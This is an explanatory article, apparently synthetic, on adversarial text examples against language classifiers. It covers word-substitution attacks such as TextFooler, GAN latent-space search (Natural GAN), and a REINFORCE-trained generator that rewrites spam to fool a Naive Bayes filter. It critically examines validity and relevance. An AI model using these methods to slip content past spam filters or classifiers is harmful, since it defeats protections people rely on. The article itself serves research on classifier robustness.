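# Adversarial text examples generated with GANs, and why the sentences can be irrelevant

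## What are adversarial text examples, and why generate them with a GAN?

An adversarial text example is a sentence or short document that a language classifier, called the target model, labels wrongly but a human reader still labels correctly. Researchers write programs that produce such examples in bulk, partly to find out where a model fails and partly to collect extra training data for it. Most of these programs swap a few words in a real sentence. Since 2017, a smaller line of work has used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to write a whole new sentence instead. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that learn to produce new data by competing with each other. Writing a new sentence allows much larger changes than swapping in a few synonyms, but the result often has little to do with the original sentence.

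In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One review complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors, and the classifier labelled it negative with 78% confidence. Their program then changed "terrible" to "horrific" in two places and to "horrifying" in a third, "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier labelled the altered review positive with 59.8% confidence, though any reader would still see it as negative.

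In this example, the target model errs and the human label stays the same, which are separate conditions. If the program had replaced "terrible" with "superb", the classifier would also have switched to "positive", but it would have been right. Running the model once is enough to establish the error. Checking that the human label stays the same, a condition known as validity, requires human readers, and attack papers have used few of them. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) listed sixteen earlier papers, eleven of which used fewer than ten readers or none.

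Many attacks use closeness to the original sentence as a stand-in for validity, because a sentence with the same meaning usually keeps the same label. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, a paper of June 2026, still has only two aims for its examples, misclassification and the greatest possible similarity to the original text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an exception to the usual pattern. If a classifier separates modern from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The opposite case, where the label stays the same but the meaning changes, matters more for GANs. "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is as negative as the film review, so it could be a valid adversarial example for the class "negative",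 but it is useless as a version of that review. Relevance, unlike validity, depends on whether the generated sentence keeps the content of the sentence it came from.

### Why text is harder than images

Research on adversarial examples began mostly with images. An attacker can change every pixel value slightly so that the classifier's answer changes but the image looks the same to a person. Text has no equivalent to this, because no English word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". Alzantot and colleagues point out that a reader can perceive every change to a text, and that replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning.

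The first GAN attacks on text used textual entailment, a task in which changing one word can change the correct answer. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. Suppose the premise is that a kid with a red hat is running. The hypothesis "a kid is running" must then be true, so the label is entailment. "The kid is asleep" cannot be true, so the label is contradiction. "A girl is running" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly this example to warn that an attack program may accept "girl" as a substitute for "kid" and so change the correct answer without anyone noticing. The standard dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), contains 570,000 pairs derived from image captions. Its hypotheses average about nine words, so an attacker has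 few words to work with.

### Word-substitution attacks

Alzantot and colleagues built their attack on a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The program makes 60 copies of the original sentence and replaces one word in each. To choose a replacement, it finds the word's eight nearest neighbours among word vectors built to place synonyms close together. It discards candidates that fit the surrounding words badly and keeps the one that most raises the target model's score for the wrong label. The program then mixes words from pairs of high-scoring copies, replaces one more word in each result, and repeats this for up to 20 generations. The attack success rate, here the share of sentences for which the search produced a wrong answer within its limits, was 97% for film reviews and 70% for entailment. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3%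 of their answers matched the original sentiment.

TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, is greedier and needs much less computation. It ranks the words by importance by deleting each in turn and measuring how far the target model's confidence drops. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 synonyms and drops those that have a different part of speech or that move the sentence too far from the original according to a sentence encoder. The encoder is a network that turns each sentence into a vector, and the angle between two vectors measures how similar the sentences are. If any remaining synonyms change the model's answer, TextFooler picks the one of these that is closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word. Against BERT, a pretrained language model and the strongest of their targets,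 the attack cut accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words.

Stilted wording is the best-documented fault of both attacks. TextFooler turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction". It also replaced "show" with "testify", a synonym only in another sense of the word, so that a man "testify the ransom money" to another. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that a large fraction of the replacement words from four common substitution methods were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker and found that 50% of TextFooler's sentences and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. They also asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic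 attack 2.70.

TextFooler and a faster version of the genetic attack mostly preserve the labels of short sentiment texts, but often make the wording a bit odd. In a survey of 378 people by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants correctly identified the sentiment of 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 84.2% of the genetic attack's, compared with 88.8% of unaltered texts. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, participants suspected that a computer was involved in 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 46.5% of the genetic attack's, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

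The other fault is that the outputs vary little, which follows from the attacks' design. TextFooler doesn't change function words such as "the" and requires each replacement to have the same part of speech. The genetic attack also keeps common articles and prepositions. Every output therefore has the length, word order and clause structure of its original. Allowing more distant synonyms gives more choice, but Jin and colleagues note that the outputs are then less similar to the originals. Requiring closer synonyms makes the attack fail far more often. After Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed that the meaning was preserved, its success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

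### Why variety matters

That collapse is a good reason to test more than synonym swaps. Morris and colleagues conclude from it that classifiers are fairly robust to swaps that really preserve meaning and grammar. But users also reorder clauses, add details and describe the same event in different words, and a model that passes a synonym test may still fail on these.

The other reason to generate adversarial examples is to use them as training data, but examples made by word substitution have a poor record in this role. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of their adversarial reviews to a training set of 25,000. The retrained classifier got nearly all of those 1,000 right but was no harder to attack with new ones. They took this as a sign that their examples were diverse, though memorisation of the added reviews, which increased the data by only 4%, would explain the result equally well.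 Jin and colleagues did report a gain, with BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews rising from 11.5% to 18.7% after retraining. Morris and colleagues later retrained on 7,382 TextFooler examples and found no significant change, averaged over five runs. More varied examples might teach a model more, which is the hope behind generating them, but none of these three experiments tested that.

A GAN looked like a way to get variety because it produces each sentence from random numbers, so new numbers give a new sentence. It also learns what sentences look like from unlabelled text, without needing a list of synonyms or grammar rules. An attacker can use it in two ways. A paired attack turns a given sentence into one adversarial version of it. An unrestricted attack writes a new sentence of a chosen class without starting from a given one, so relevance in the sense above does not apply.

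### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method for images. One network, the generator, turns a vector of random numbers into a piece of artificial data. Another, the discriminator, receives either real data or the generator's output and estimates the probability that what it received is real. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police: each side improves because the other does. The game has one formula:

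$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real data item, $z$ is the random vector, $G(z)$ is the generator's output, $D(\cdot)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that its input is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws. Training adjusts the discriminator to make the sum large and the generator to make it small. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for real items and 0.1 for artificial ones, the sum is about −0.21. If the generator becomes so good that the discriminator can only output 0.5 for every item, the sum drops to about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the sum reaches this minimum only when the artificial data has exactly the same distribution as the real data.

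Training adjusts both networks using gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the objective changes when that weight changes slightly. Early in training, the discriminator rejects everything the generator makes with near certainty, so the term $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ becomes almost flat and the generator gets hardly any gradient. The generator may also map many different random vectors to the same output, so a badly trained GAN can lose the variety that made it attractive.

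Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, dealt with the flat gradient by changing what the networks measure. Picture two distributions as two heaps of earth. The Wasserstein distance, or earth-mover distance, is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Their example is two parallel lines a distance $d$ apart. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original game minimises when the discriminator is optimal, has the same value for every gap above zero, so it gives no hint that moving the lines closer would help. The Wasserstein distance is simply $d$, and it shrinks as the lines approach each other. In the notation of Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, who built the first of the GAN attacks on text, the objective becomes

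$$\min_\theta \max_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_x}[C_\omega(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[C_\omega(G_\theta(z))]$$

where $p_x$ is the distribution of real data and $p_z$ the distribution of the random vectors. $G_\theta$ is the generator with weights $\theta$, and $C_\omega$ is the discriminator with weights $\omega$. It now returns a score of any size instead of a probability, and since it no longer classifies anything, the literature calls it a critic. The critic's training widens the gap between the average score of real data and that of artificial data, and the generator's training narrows it.

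The gap equals the Wasserstein distance only if the critic's score never changes faster than its input, a property called 1-Lipschitz. Arjovsky and colleagues roughly enforced this by clipping every weight to a small range after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty that grows as the size of the critic's gradient with respect to its input moves away from 1. With this penalty, they trained many network designs on which the older methods failed.

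The word "adversarial" has two senses here. In a GAN, it describes how the generator trains against a discriminator, which has no use outside training. An adversarial example is an attack on a separate target model, such as a sentiment classifier. A GAN trained on film reviews produces imitation film reviews, and the classifier may well label all of them correctly, so an attack needs a further step that involves the target model. The literature sometimes blurs the two senses. *A Survey on Text Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (de Rosa and Papa, 2022) presents GANs as an answer to the vulnerability of classifiers, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues proposed them as a way to model data.

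### Getting a gradient past a choice of words

The generator learns only if a small change in its weights produces a small change in the discriminator's output. This holds for images because both networks are differentiable functions, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs requires, so the gradient can pass from the discriminator through the pixels to the generator. A text generator, however, scores every word in its vocabulary and then picks one. If "great" has the highest score, raising that score slightly doesn't change the pick, so the discriminator receives the same sentence and the gradient is zero. If the score falls far enough, the pick changes abruptly to another word.

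One way around the problem is to score each generated sentence by how likely the discriminator thinks it is to be real, and use that score as a reward. An algorithm called REINFORCE then makes the word choices in high-scoring sentences more probable. No gradient has to pass through the chosen words, because the algorithm adjusts only the probabilities from which the generator drew them. To score a half-finished sentence, the program completes it several times at random and averages the scores, as de Rosa and Papa describe. The drawback is that a single score for a sentence doesn't show which other word would have been better.

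The alternative, Gumbel-softmax, softens the choice itself. Instead of one word, the generator passes on a blend of all the words, with weights

$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{e^{(w_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(w_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

where $w_i$ is the generator's score for word $i$, $g_i$ is random noise from a distribution named after the statistician Gumbel, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. The noise keeps the choice random, as a draw from the vocabulary should be. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "great", "fine" and "dull", with scores 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and the noise happens to be 0.2, 0.6 and −0.3. The totals are 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and the weights come out as follows.

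| Temperature | great | fine | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Now, raising the score of "great" by 0.1 at temperature 1 increases its weight from 0.574 to 0.598, which slightly changes the discriminator's output and so provides a gradient. At temperature 0.1 the blend is nearly a real word, but the same change moves its weight by only 0.004. At temperature 10 the discriminator receives a nearly even blend of three words, which no real sentence contains. In practice, one has to pick a temperature that keeps the blend reasonably close to a real word while still giving a usable gradient.

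A GAN can also avoid generating words directly by working with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder compresses a sentence into a fixed-length vector of numbers, called its code, and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from the code. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the rebuilt sentence and the original. Codes are continuous, like pixels, so a GAN can learn to produce realistic ones with ordinary gradients, and the decoder then turns them into words. Zhao and colleagues used a model of this type, the adversarially regularised autoencoder, for their attack. The attack searches the latent space, the space of vectors the generator takes as input, for a point whose sentence changes the target model's answer. Any mistakes the decoder makes appear in that sentence. Jin and colleagues recall that other researchers found GANs intractable on text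 and saw meanings shift in the latent space, and that simpler methods, such as misspelling or removing words, followed in response.

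## How does searching a GAN's latent space produce an adversarial sentence?

Attacks on image classifiers usually add faint noise that no camera would produce. Zhao and colleagues objected that such attacks reveal little about a classifier in ordinary use, where that noise is unlikely to occur. They wanted adversarial examples that could pass for real data, which they called "natural". Their method is a paired attack that treats the target model as a black box. The program sends inputs and reads the answers, with no access to the model's weights or gradients. The method needs a collection of ordinary sentences but no labels for them. Zhao and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey, named the method "Natural GAN".

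A toy example in the paper's appendix shows why the method searches the latent space. In the example, real data lies along a winding curve, and the target model's decision boundary is a horizontal line. From a point below the line, the shortest way across is straight up, but that leaves the curve and ends where no real data could be. The nearest real point on the other side is further away, along the curve. A generator trained on real data produces points on or near the curve, so a small change to its input should move the output along it. For text, this should give another grammatical sentence with a similar meaning, whereas leaving the curve would give a garbled string.

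### From sentence to code to noise

The attack on text adds a new network, the inverter, to the four that make up the adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE): an encoder, a decoder, a generator and a critic. Jake Zhao, Kim and colleagues designed the ARAE to generate text (*Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, 2017). Jake Zhao is a different person from Zhengli Zhao, who led the work on attacks.

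An ordinary autoencoder can do its job even if similar sentences have very different codes and the points between them decode to nonsense. ARAE adds a GAN to impose some order. Its training repeats three steps:

1. The encoder and decoder adjust so that the decoder rebuilds each sentence from its code.
2. The critic learns to give high scores to the codes of real sentences and low scores to the codes that the generator makes from random noise.
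3. The encoder and the generator both adjust to shrink the gap between the two average scores.

The gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[C_\omega(E_\phi(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[C_\omega(G_\theta(z))]$$

where $E_\phi(x)$ is the code of a real sentence $x$ and $G_\theta(z)$ is the code that the generator makes from a noise vector $z$. This is the Wasserstein objective with codes in place of sentences. In an ordinary GAN the real data stays fixed and only the generator moves. Here the encoder moves as well, and the codes of real sentences drift towards a shape that the generator can imitate.

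Zhao and colleagues trained their version of ARAE on SNLI sentences of up to ten words. They replaced the original encoder with a convolutional network, which reads a few neighbouring words at a time, because it gave more coherent sentences. The encoder turns a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and the generator makes the same kind of code from 100 random numbers. The decoder, a long short-term memory (LSTM) recurrent network, then turns the code into a sentence word by word.

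That much turns noise into sentences. A paired attack starts from a given sentence, however, and needs the noise vector that would have produced it. The inverter estimates this vector. Once the other networks have finished training, the inverter learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert G_\theta(I_\gamma(E_\phi(x))) - E_\phi(x)\rVert + \mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{JSD}(z,\, I_\gamma(G_\theta(z)))]$$

where $I_\gamma$ is the inverter with weights $\gamma$ and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The first term begins with a real sentence. It converts the sentence's code to noise, runs the generator on that noise, and measures how far the new code lies from the old one. The second term begins with noise. It grows when the vectors that the inverter recovers from generated codes don't look like the normally distributed noise that went in.

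Neither term normally reaches zero, so the reconstructed sentence may differ from the original even before the attack changes anything. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate inverter puts the search in the wrong neighbourhood, and they got better results by fine-tuning the recovered vector. They also had to balance the sizes of the generator, critic and inverter to keep training from collapsing. *AdvExpander* (2020), which proposes a different attack, suggests that the original dataset may be too small for the inverter to learn a smooth latent space.

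### What the search looks for

For a sentence $x$ and a target model $f$, the attack looks for

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\, \lVert \tilde z - I(x)\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

Here $I(x)$ means the encoder followed by the inverter, and $G(z)$ means the generator followed by the decoder. The formula selects the latent point nearest to the original sentence's point, among those whose sentences change the target model's answer.

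The formula contains no human label, so it doesn't check whether the true class has stayed the same, and it can be satisfied even when the model is right to change its answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge an "implicit assumption" that small moves in the latent space leave the true class unchanged, and they saw some larger moves change it. They reply that noise attacks on images have the same problem once the noise is strong enough, and that a model which needs such large changes is evidently hard to fool, so the distance is still useful for comparing models. This is a fair defence of using the distance for comparison, but it doesn't help anyone who wants correctly labelled adversarial examples to train on.

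### The two search algorithms

The program has no gradients from the target model, so it has to guess and check. The simpler of the two algorithms, iterative stochastic search, works outwards from the latent point of the original sentence. It draws 100 random vectors with lengths between 0 and 0.01, adds each to that point, decodes the results and queries the target model on all of them. If no answer changes, it draws another 100 with lengths between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. When a batch contains sentences that change the answer, the program returns the one nearest to the original and stops.

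In an example with made-up numbers, the target model labels "The man is walking his dog" a contradiction of some premise. The first 23 shells, out to a radius of 0.23, produce 2,300 sentences that all get the same label. In the next shell, three of the 100 sentences get a different label, at distances of 0.233, 0.236 and 0.239. The program returns the closest, at 0.233, after 2,400 queries.

Hybrid shrinking search starts wide and closes in. Whenever a pass finds a hit, the outer limit moves in to the distance of the nearest hit and the inner limit goes back to zero. Whenever a pass finds nothing, the inner limit moves halfway to the outer one, so that the next 100 samples fall in a thinner shell. On the same made-up sentence, with a starting range of 0.40, the run might go like this:

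| Pass | Distances searched | Nearest hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.32 | none |
| 3 | 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.24 | none |
| 5 | 0.12 to 0.24 | none |
| 6 | 0.18 to 0.24 | none |
| 7 | 0.21 to 0.24 | none |
| 8 | 0.225 to 0.24 | none |

The remaining range is now narrower than 0.01, so the program starts stepping inwards, one shell of width 0.01 at a time. Between 0.23 and 0.24 it finds a hit at 0.234. The next two shells inwards are empty, and if the program's limit is two empty shells in a row, it stops and returns the sentence at 0.234. The search takes eleven passes and 1,100 queries, and the result is nearly the same. Zhao and colleagues measured a speed-up of about four times in their own runs.

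The paper describes both algorithms as guaranteed to find an adversary, but this assumes that one exists. If none does, the simple search runs forever. The hybrid search returns nothing if it finds no adversary in its starting range. Neither algorithm necessarily finds the nearest adversary, because 100 random samples cover very little of a shell in 100 dimensions, so the distance the program reports is an upper bound on the true minimum.

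### Results on textual entailment

In the main text experiment, the program changed the hypothesis and left the premise alone. Zhao and colleagues ran the hybrid search on 1,260 test sentences against each of three classifiers, all from 2017 or earlier. The embedding classifier averages the word vectors and passes the average through a single layer, so it ignores word order. The LSTM classifier reads the words in sequence. The TreeLSTM follows each sentence's grammatical structure and was among the best entailment models of its day.

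| Target model | Test accuracy | Mean latent distance | Share of sentences on which this model needed the largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 62.04% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 0.66 |

They report distances instead of an attack success rate because the search continues until the model's answer changes. The search had to go further for more accurate models, and they conclude that the method can rank black-box classifiers without labelled test data. For text, the evidence comes from three models, and distance hardly distinguishes the two weaker ones. They have better evidence from images, where they trained 80 networks on handwritten digits, varying the size, regularisation and amount of training data, and found a strong correlation between accuracy and mean distance.

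These distances are small compared with the length of a typical noise vector. If the noise is standard normal, as in ARAE, a vector of 100 numbers has a length of about 10, so a move of 0.26 is less than 3% of that. Sentences with noticeably different content must therefore lie very close together in the latent space.

Pretrained language models such as BERT, which Jin and colleagues attacked two years later, have since replaced all three classifiers. The distance one had to move a sentence to fool a TreeLSTM in 2017 doesn't indicate how a current model would do.

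The human evaluation was a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses to each question. Readers judged the generated hypotheses grammatical in 86% of cases when the target was the LSTM and 78% when it was the TreeLSTM. They judged the hypotheses similar to the original in 81% and 58% of cases, respectively. If each pair received four responses, each figure is based on 80 answers, and answers about the same sentence are hardly independent. Zhao and colleagues leave a more detailed user study for later.

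They read the drop from 0.81 to 0.58 as support for their ranking, since fooling the better model again took bigger changes. But the same drop is a problem for a paired attack. Readers saw no similarity in about two out of five cases against the strongest of the three targets, so relevance was worst where an attack would be most useful. The pilot also doesn't establish validity, because it asked readers about grammar and similarity but not about which label the new pair deserved.

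### What the outputs look like

The paper prints the full outputs for two premises in a table. In the top half, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", and the original hypothesis, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. In the bottom half, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees", and the original hypothesis, "The man is lost in the woods", is neutral.

| Target model | Generated hypothesis | Change in the model's answer |
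|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The man is walking by the dog. | contradiction to entailment |
| LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | contradiction to entailment |
| TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | contradiction to neutral |
| Embedding | The man is lost at the woods. | contradiction to neutral |
| LSTM | The man is crying in the woods. | neutral to contradiction |
| TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed. | neutral to contradiction |

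The method should produce sentences like "The person is walking a dog." It is fluent and keeps the content, and the LSTM's new answer is clearly wrong because a man at a grill is not walking a dog. "The man is crying in the woods" also works, because we can't tell from the premise whether he is crying.

The sentence about winning a race is a valid adversarial example, because a man at a grill isn't winning a race and the correct label is still contradiction. But it drops both the walk and the dog, so it is no longer a version of the original. "The man is lost in a bed" keeps half the wording, but a man walking among large trees is not in a bed, so the TreeLSTM's new answer appears to be correct rather than an error. For "lost at the woods", the embedding classifier got the original pair wrong and the altered one right. Half of these six outputs, then, are adversarial examples that also keep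 the content. Six printed examples are too few to estimate a rate, but two of the three failures came from the TreeLSTM.

The paper also lists neighbours of two original sentences to show what small moves in the latent space do, but doesn't test them on a target model. The neighbours of "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach" include "Some dogs are running on a grassy field" and "A dog is running down a trail". For "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", the first neighbour omits only the stage. In the next three, the man plays an acoustic guitar, an accordion, and "with an electronic device", and in the last he "is playing with an elephant".

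Zhao and colleagues describe these perturbations as grammatical and semantically close to the originals. They are grammatical, but all five neighbours of the first sentence leave out the beach, and all five of the second leave out the stage. The neighbour that mentions an elephant keeps little more of its original than a man and the verb. Researchers working on text attacks later complained that such outputs have little to do with the input.

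### Probing a translation system

Zhao and colleagues also used the same generator and inverter to test Google Translate, from English to German, as it stood on 15 October 2017. A translation has no class label, so they replaced "the answer changes" with a probing function, a test that the translation either passes or fails. One test checked whether the German contained the word "stehen" ("stand"). Starting from a sentence about a man and woman sitting on the sidewalk, the search found "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google translated correctly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this exposes no weakness and suggest using it to help language learners. A more useful test looked for English sentences with two verbs whose translation had only one. "People sitting in a living room eating" became "Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen", which merges "living room" and "eating"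 into one compound noun. "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" became the German for "She cooks for a wedding". Zhao and colleagues infer that the system often drops English "-ing" verbs. They print only a few examples, and some of the English is odd, such as "A man is laughing walking down the ground", so the input may be partly responsible for the errors.

### What the GAN itself contributes

The basic idea, to move a sentence's vector slightly and decode the result, doesn't require a generator or an inverter. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Sentence Generation with Gradient-based Perturbation*, left both out. Their target was an LSTM sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews, and they trained a decoder to turn the classifier's own internal code $c$ back into text. Then they moved the code one step towards the opposite label:

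$$c_{\text{adv}} = c - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_c\, L(h(c),\, y_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the part of the classifier that follows the encoder, $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the opposite label, and $L$ is the loss, which is small when the classifier predicts $y_{\text{adv}}$. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so every number in the code changes by the same amount $\varepsilon$. Computing the step requires full access to the classifier, but it replaces hundreds or thousands of queries.

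Raters compared 600 of the outputs with those of an older word-substitution attack and scored the decoded sentences higher for readability, 0.63 against 0.37. Validity was poor for both attacks, with raters giving the original sentiment to only 46.6% of the decoded sentences and 45.9% of the word-substitution ones. For example, a review that praised the staff of a tyre shop as knowledgeable and incredibly helpful became one that called them "pretty busy" and "not knowledgeable", so a classifier that labels the new review negative is correct.

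This also undercuts Hsieh and colleagues' test on Amazon's commercial sentiment service. The service's accuracy fell from 77% to 61% on the same sentences, and they present this as a successful black-box attack. But human readers gave the original label less often than the service did, so much of the drop may come from the service correctly labeling sentences whose sentiment had changed.

Hsieh and colleagues come close to testing the attack without a GAN, but they trained their encoder with ARAE's regularisation, which keeps part of the GAN. Their figures can't be compared directly with those of Zhao and colleagues, because they attacked sentiment in reviews of up to 30 word pieces rather than entailment in sentences of ten words or fewer, and they asked their raters different questions. *T3* (2019) is a clearer example of an attack without a GAN. It encodes a sentence with an autoencoder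 built on the sentence's grammatical tree, then uses an optimiser to search for the smallest change to the code that makes the target model give a chosen wrong answer. In one example, it changed "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" to "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988". *T3* appends such sentences to an existing paragraph, so they don't have to work as replacements for existing text.

The best evidence on what the GAN adds comes from experiments with ARAE, in which Zhao, Kim and colleagues swapped words in a sentence, encoded the scrambled version, and tested how well the decoder could recover the original. They measured the error as the negative log-probability of the original sentence, so lower is better.

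| Error after | no swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 4 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 1.06 | 4.51 | 6.61 | 9.14 | 9.97 |
| ARAE | 2.19 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 6.86 | 7.47 |

With no swaps, the plain autoencoder is clearly better. If the logarithms are natural, it gives the exact original a typical probability of about 35%, against 11% for ARAE. ARAE does better after even one swap, and its lead grows with each further swap. Given a scrambled version of "Pets galloping down the street", the plain autoencoder returned "Pets riding the down galloping", and ARAE returned "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine". The GAN had made the output a proper English sentence, but a different one from the original.

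A second experiment varied the weight of the GAN term in a model that rewrote Yelp reviews to have the opposite sentiment while keeping the rest of the content. Word overlap with the original, measured by BLEU, fell from 37.28 for the plain autoencoder to 31.15 with a GAN weight of 1 and 20.18 with a weight of 10. The share of reviews whose sentiment flipped, as judged by an automatic classifier, rose from 59.3% to 73.4% and then to 81.8%. The paper notes that the adversarial term tends to make the text less similar to the original. In an attack, a larger GAN weight should likewise make the outputs more fluent, easier to push across a decision boundary, and less related to the original sentence.

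Zhao, Dua and Singh didn't run their search on a plain autoencoder, so their results don't show how large that trade-off was in the attack. They mention that a variational autoencoder, which shapes its codes with a formula instead of a critic, could replace the GAN. They say they prefer GANs because GANs give sharper images, but that reason doesn't apply to sentences. A better reason was available in 2017. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues tried a variational autoencoder on text, it ignored the latent code, and an adversarial autoencoder with a fixed noise distribution kept generating the same sentences. Searching the latent space can't work with either model.

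## How can a generator be trained to produce attacks directly?

Searching a latent space takes hundreds or thousands of queries per sentence because the generator is trained without the target model. The alternative is to include the target model's outputs in the training objective. Training then takes longer, but the trained generator produces an attack in a single pass without querying the target. The objective also has to preserve the original text's meaning, since the easiest way to get a "negative" label from a sentiment classifier is to write a negative review.

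### The target model in the discriminator's place

*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) replaces the discriminator in a text GAN with the target model, a spam filter. The generator rewrites a spam message, the filter returns the probability that the new version is legitimate mail, and REINFORCE uses this probability as a reward. The attacker needs the filter's confidence but not its weights. The filter doesn't change during training, so the two models are not trained against each other, and Wong calls the method "GAN-inspired".

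If that were the whole reward, any legitimate-looking message would do. Wong therefore added a separate network, the "impartial judge", to measure whether the rewrite still resembles the original:

$$R(x, x') = \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, Q(x') + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \cos\big(J(x),\, J(x')\big)$$

Here $x$ is the spam message, $x'$ the rewrite, $Q$ the filter's probability that the rewrite is legitimate, and $J$ the judge's vector for a message. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The weights $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ add up to 1. The judge is an autoencoder trained without spam labels to reconstruct emails, so it should not share the filter's weaknesses.

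The test used about 33,700 messages from the Enron spam dataset, each cut to 30 words, with the vocabulary limited to 4,628 words. The filter was a Naive Bayes classifier with 96.0% validation accuracy. Wong trained the generator on 1,717 spam messages held out from both the filter and the judge, and tried several weightings. The table shows an excerpt from one message at two weightings.

| Weight on fooling the filter | Original | Rewrite | Probability of "legitimate" |
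|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | we have updated our programs list, now we have more fresh version of program | we have updated our programs list, we have have your version of programs | from 0.00008 to 0.002 |
| 0.95 | why pay more? get free life insurance quotes from the very best | why pay us? get your online insurance quotes from the very best | from 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Both rewrites keep most of the content, and the filter still labels both as spam by a wide margin. Wong acknowledges that such examples raise the filter's confidence in the wrong label, but not past the 0.5 threshold, and does not report an attack success rate.

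The type of filter explains much of this. Naive Bayes ignores word order and multiplies one factor per word, based on how much more often the word occurs in legitimate mail than in spam. In the insurance message, swapping three words raised the probability that the message is legitimate thirteenfold, but it would have to rise by a further factor of about 10¹⁵ to reach 0.5. At the same rate, that would take about 40 more swaps, and the message has at most 30 words.

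### What a weighted sum rewards

Even at the weighting that favours attack most, the thirteenfold rise adds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ to the reward, while a drop of 0.001 in the cosine subtracts 0.00005. Careful word swaps on clear-cut spam therefore raise the reward too little to affect training.

The generator can score highly by changing a message drastically. Suppose fooling the filter and staying similar to the original have equal weight. An exact copy of a spam message scores 0.5, all of it for similarity. A string of Enron business jargon that the filter classifies as legitimate with full confidence scores 0.6, even if its cosine similarity to the original is only 0.2. If fooling the filter has a weight of 0.95, the copy scores 0.05 and the jargon 0.96. A fluent rewrite that fooled the filter would score higher than both, but the generator first has to find one by chance.

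As training went on, some of Wong's outputs became pure jargon, made up entirely of words typical of Enron's internal mail, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz". Others drifted away from their subject, especially at high attack weights. For example, a lottery notification turned into "our teens health health promotions". Within one to four passes over the data, the generator in every run ended up repeating a few near-meaningless words. This made a systematic evaluation infeasible, so the findings rest on Wong's own reading of sampled outputs.

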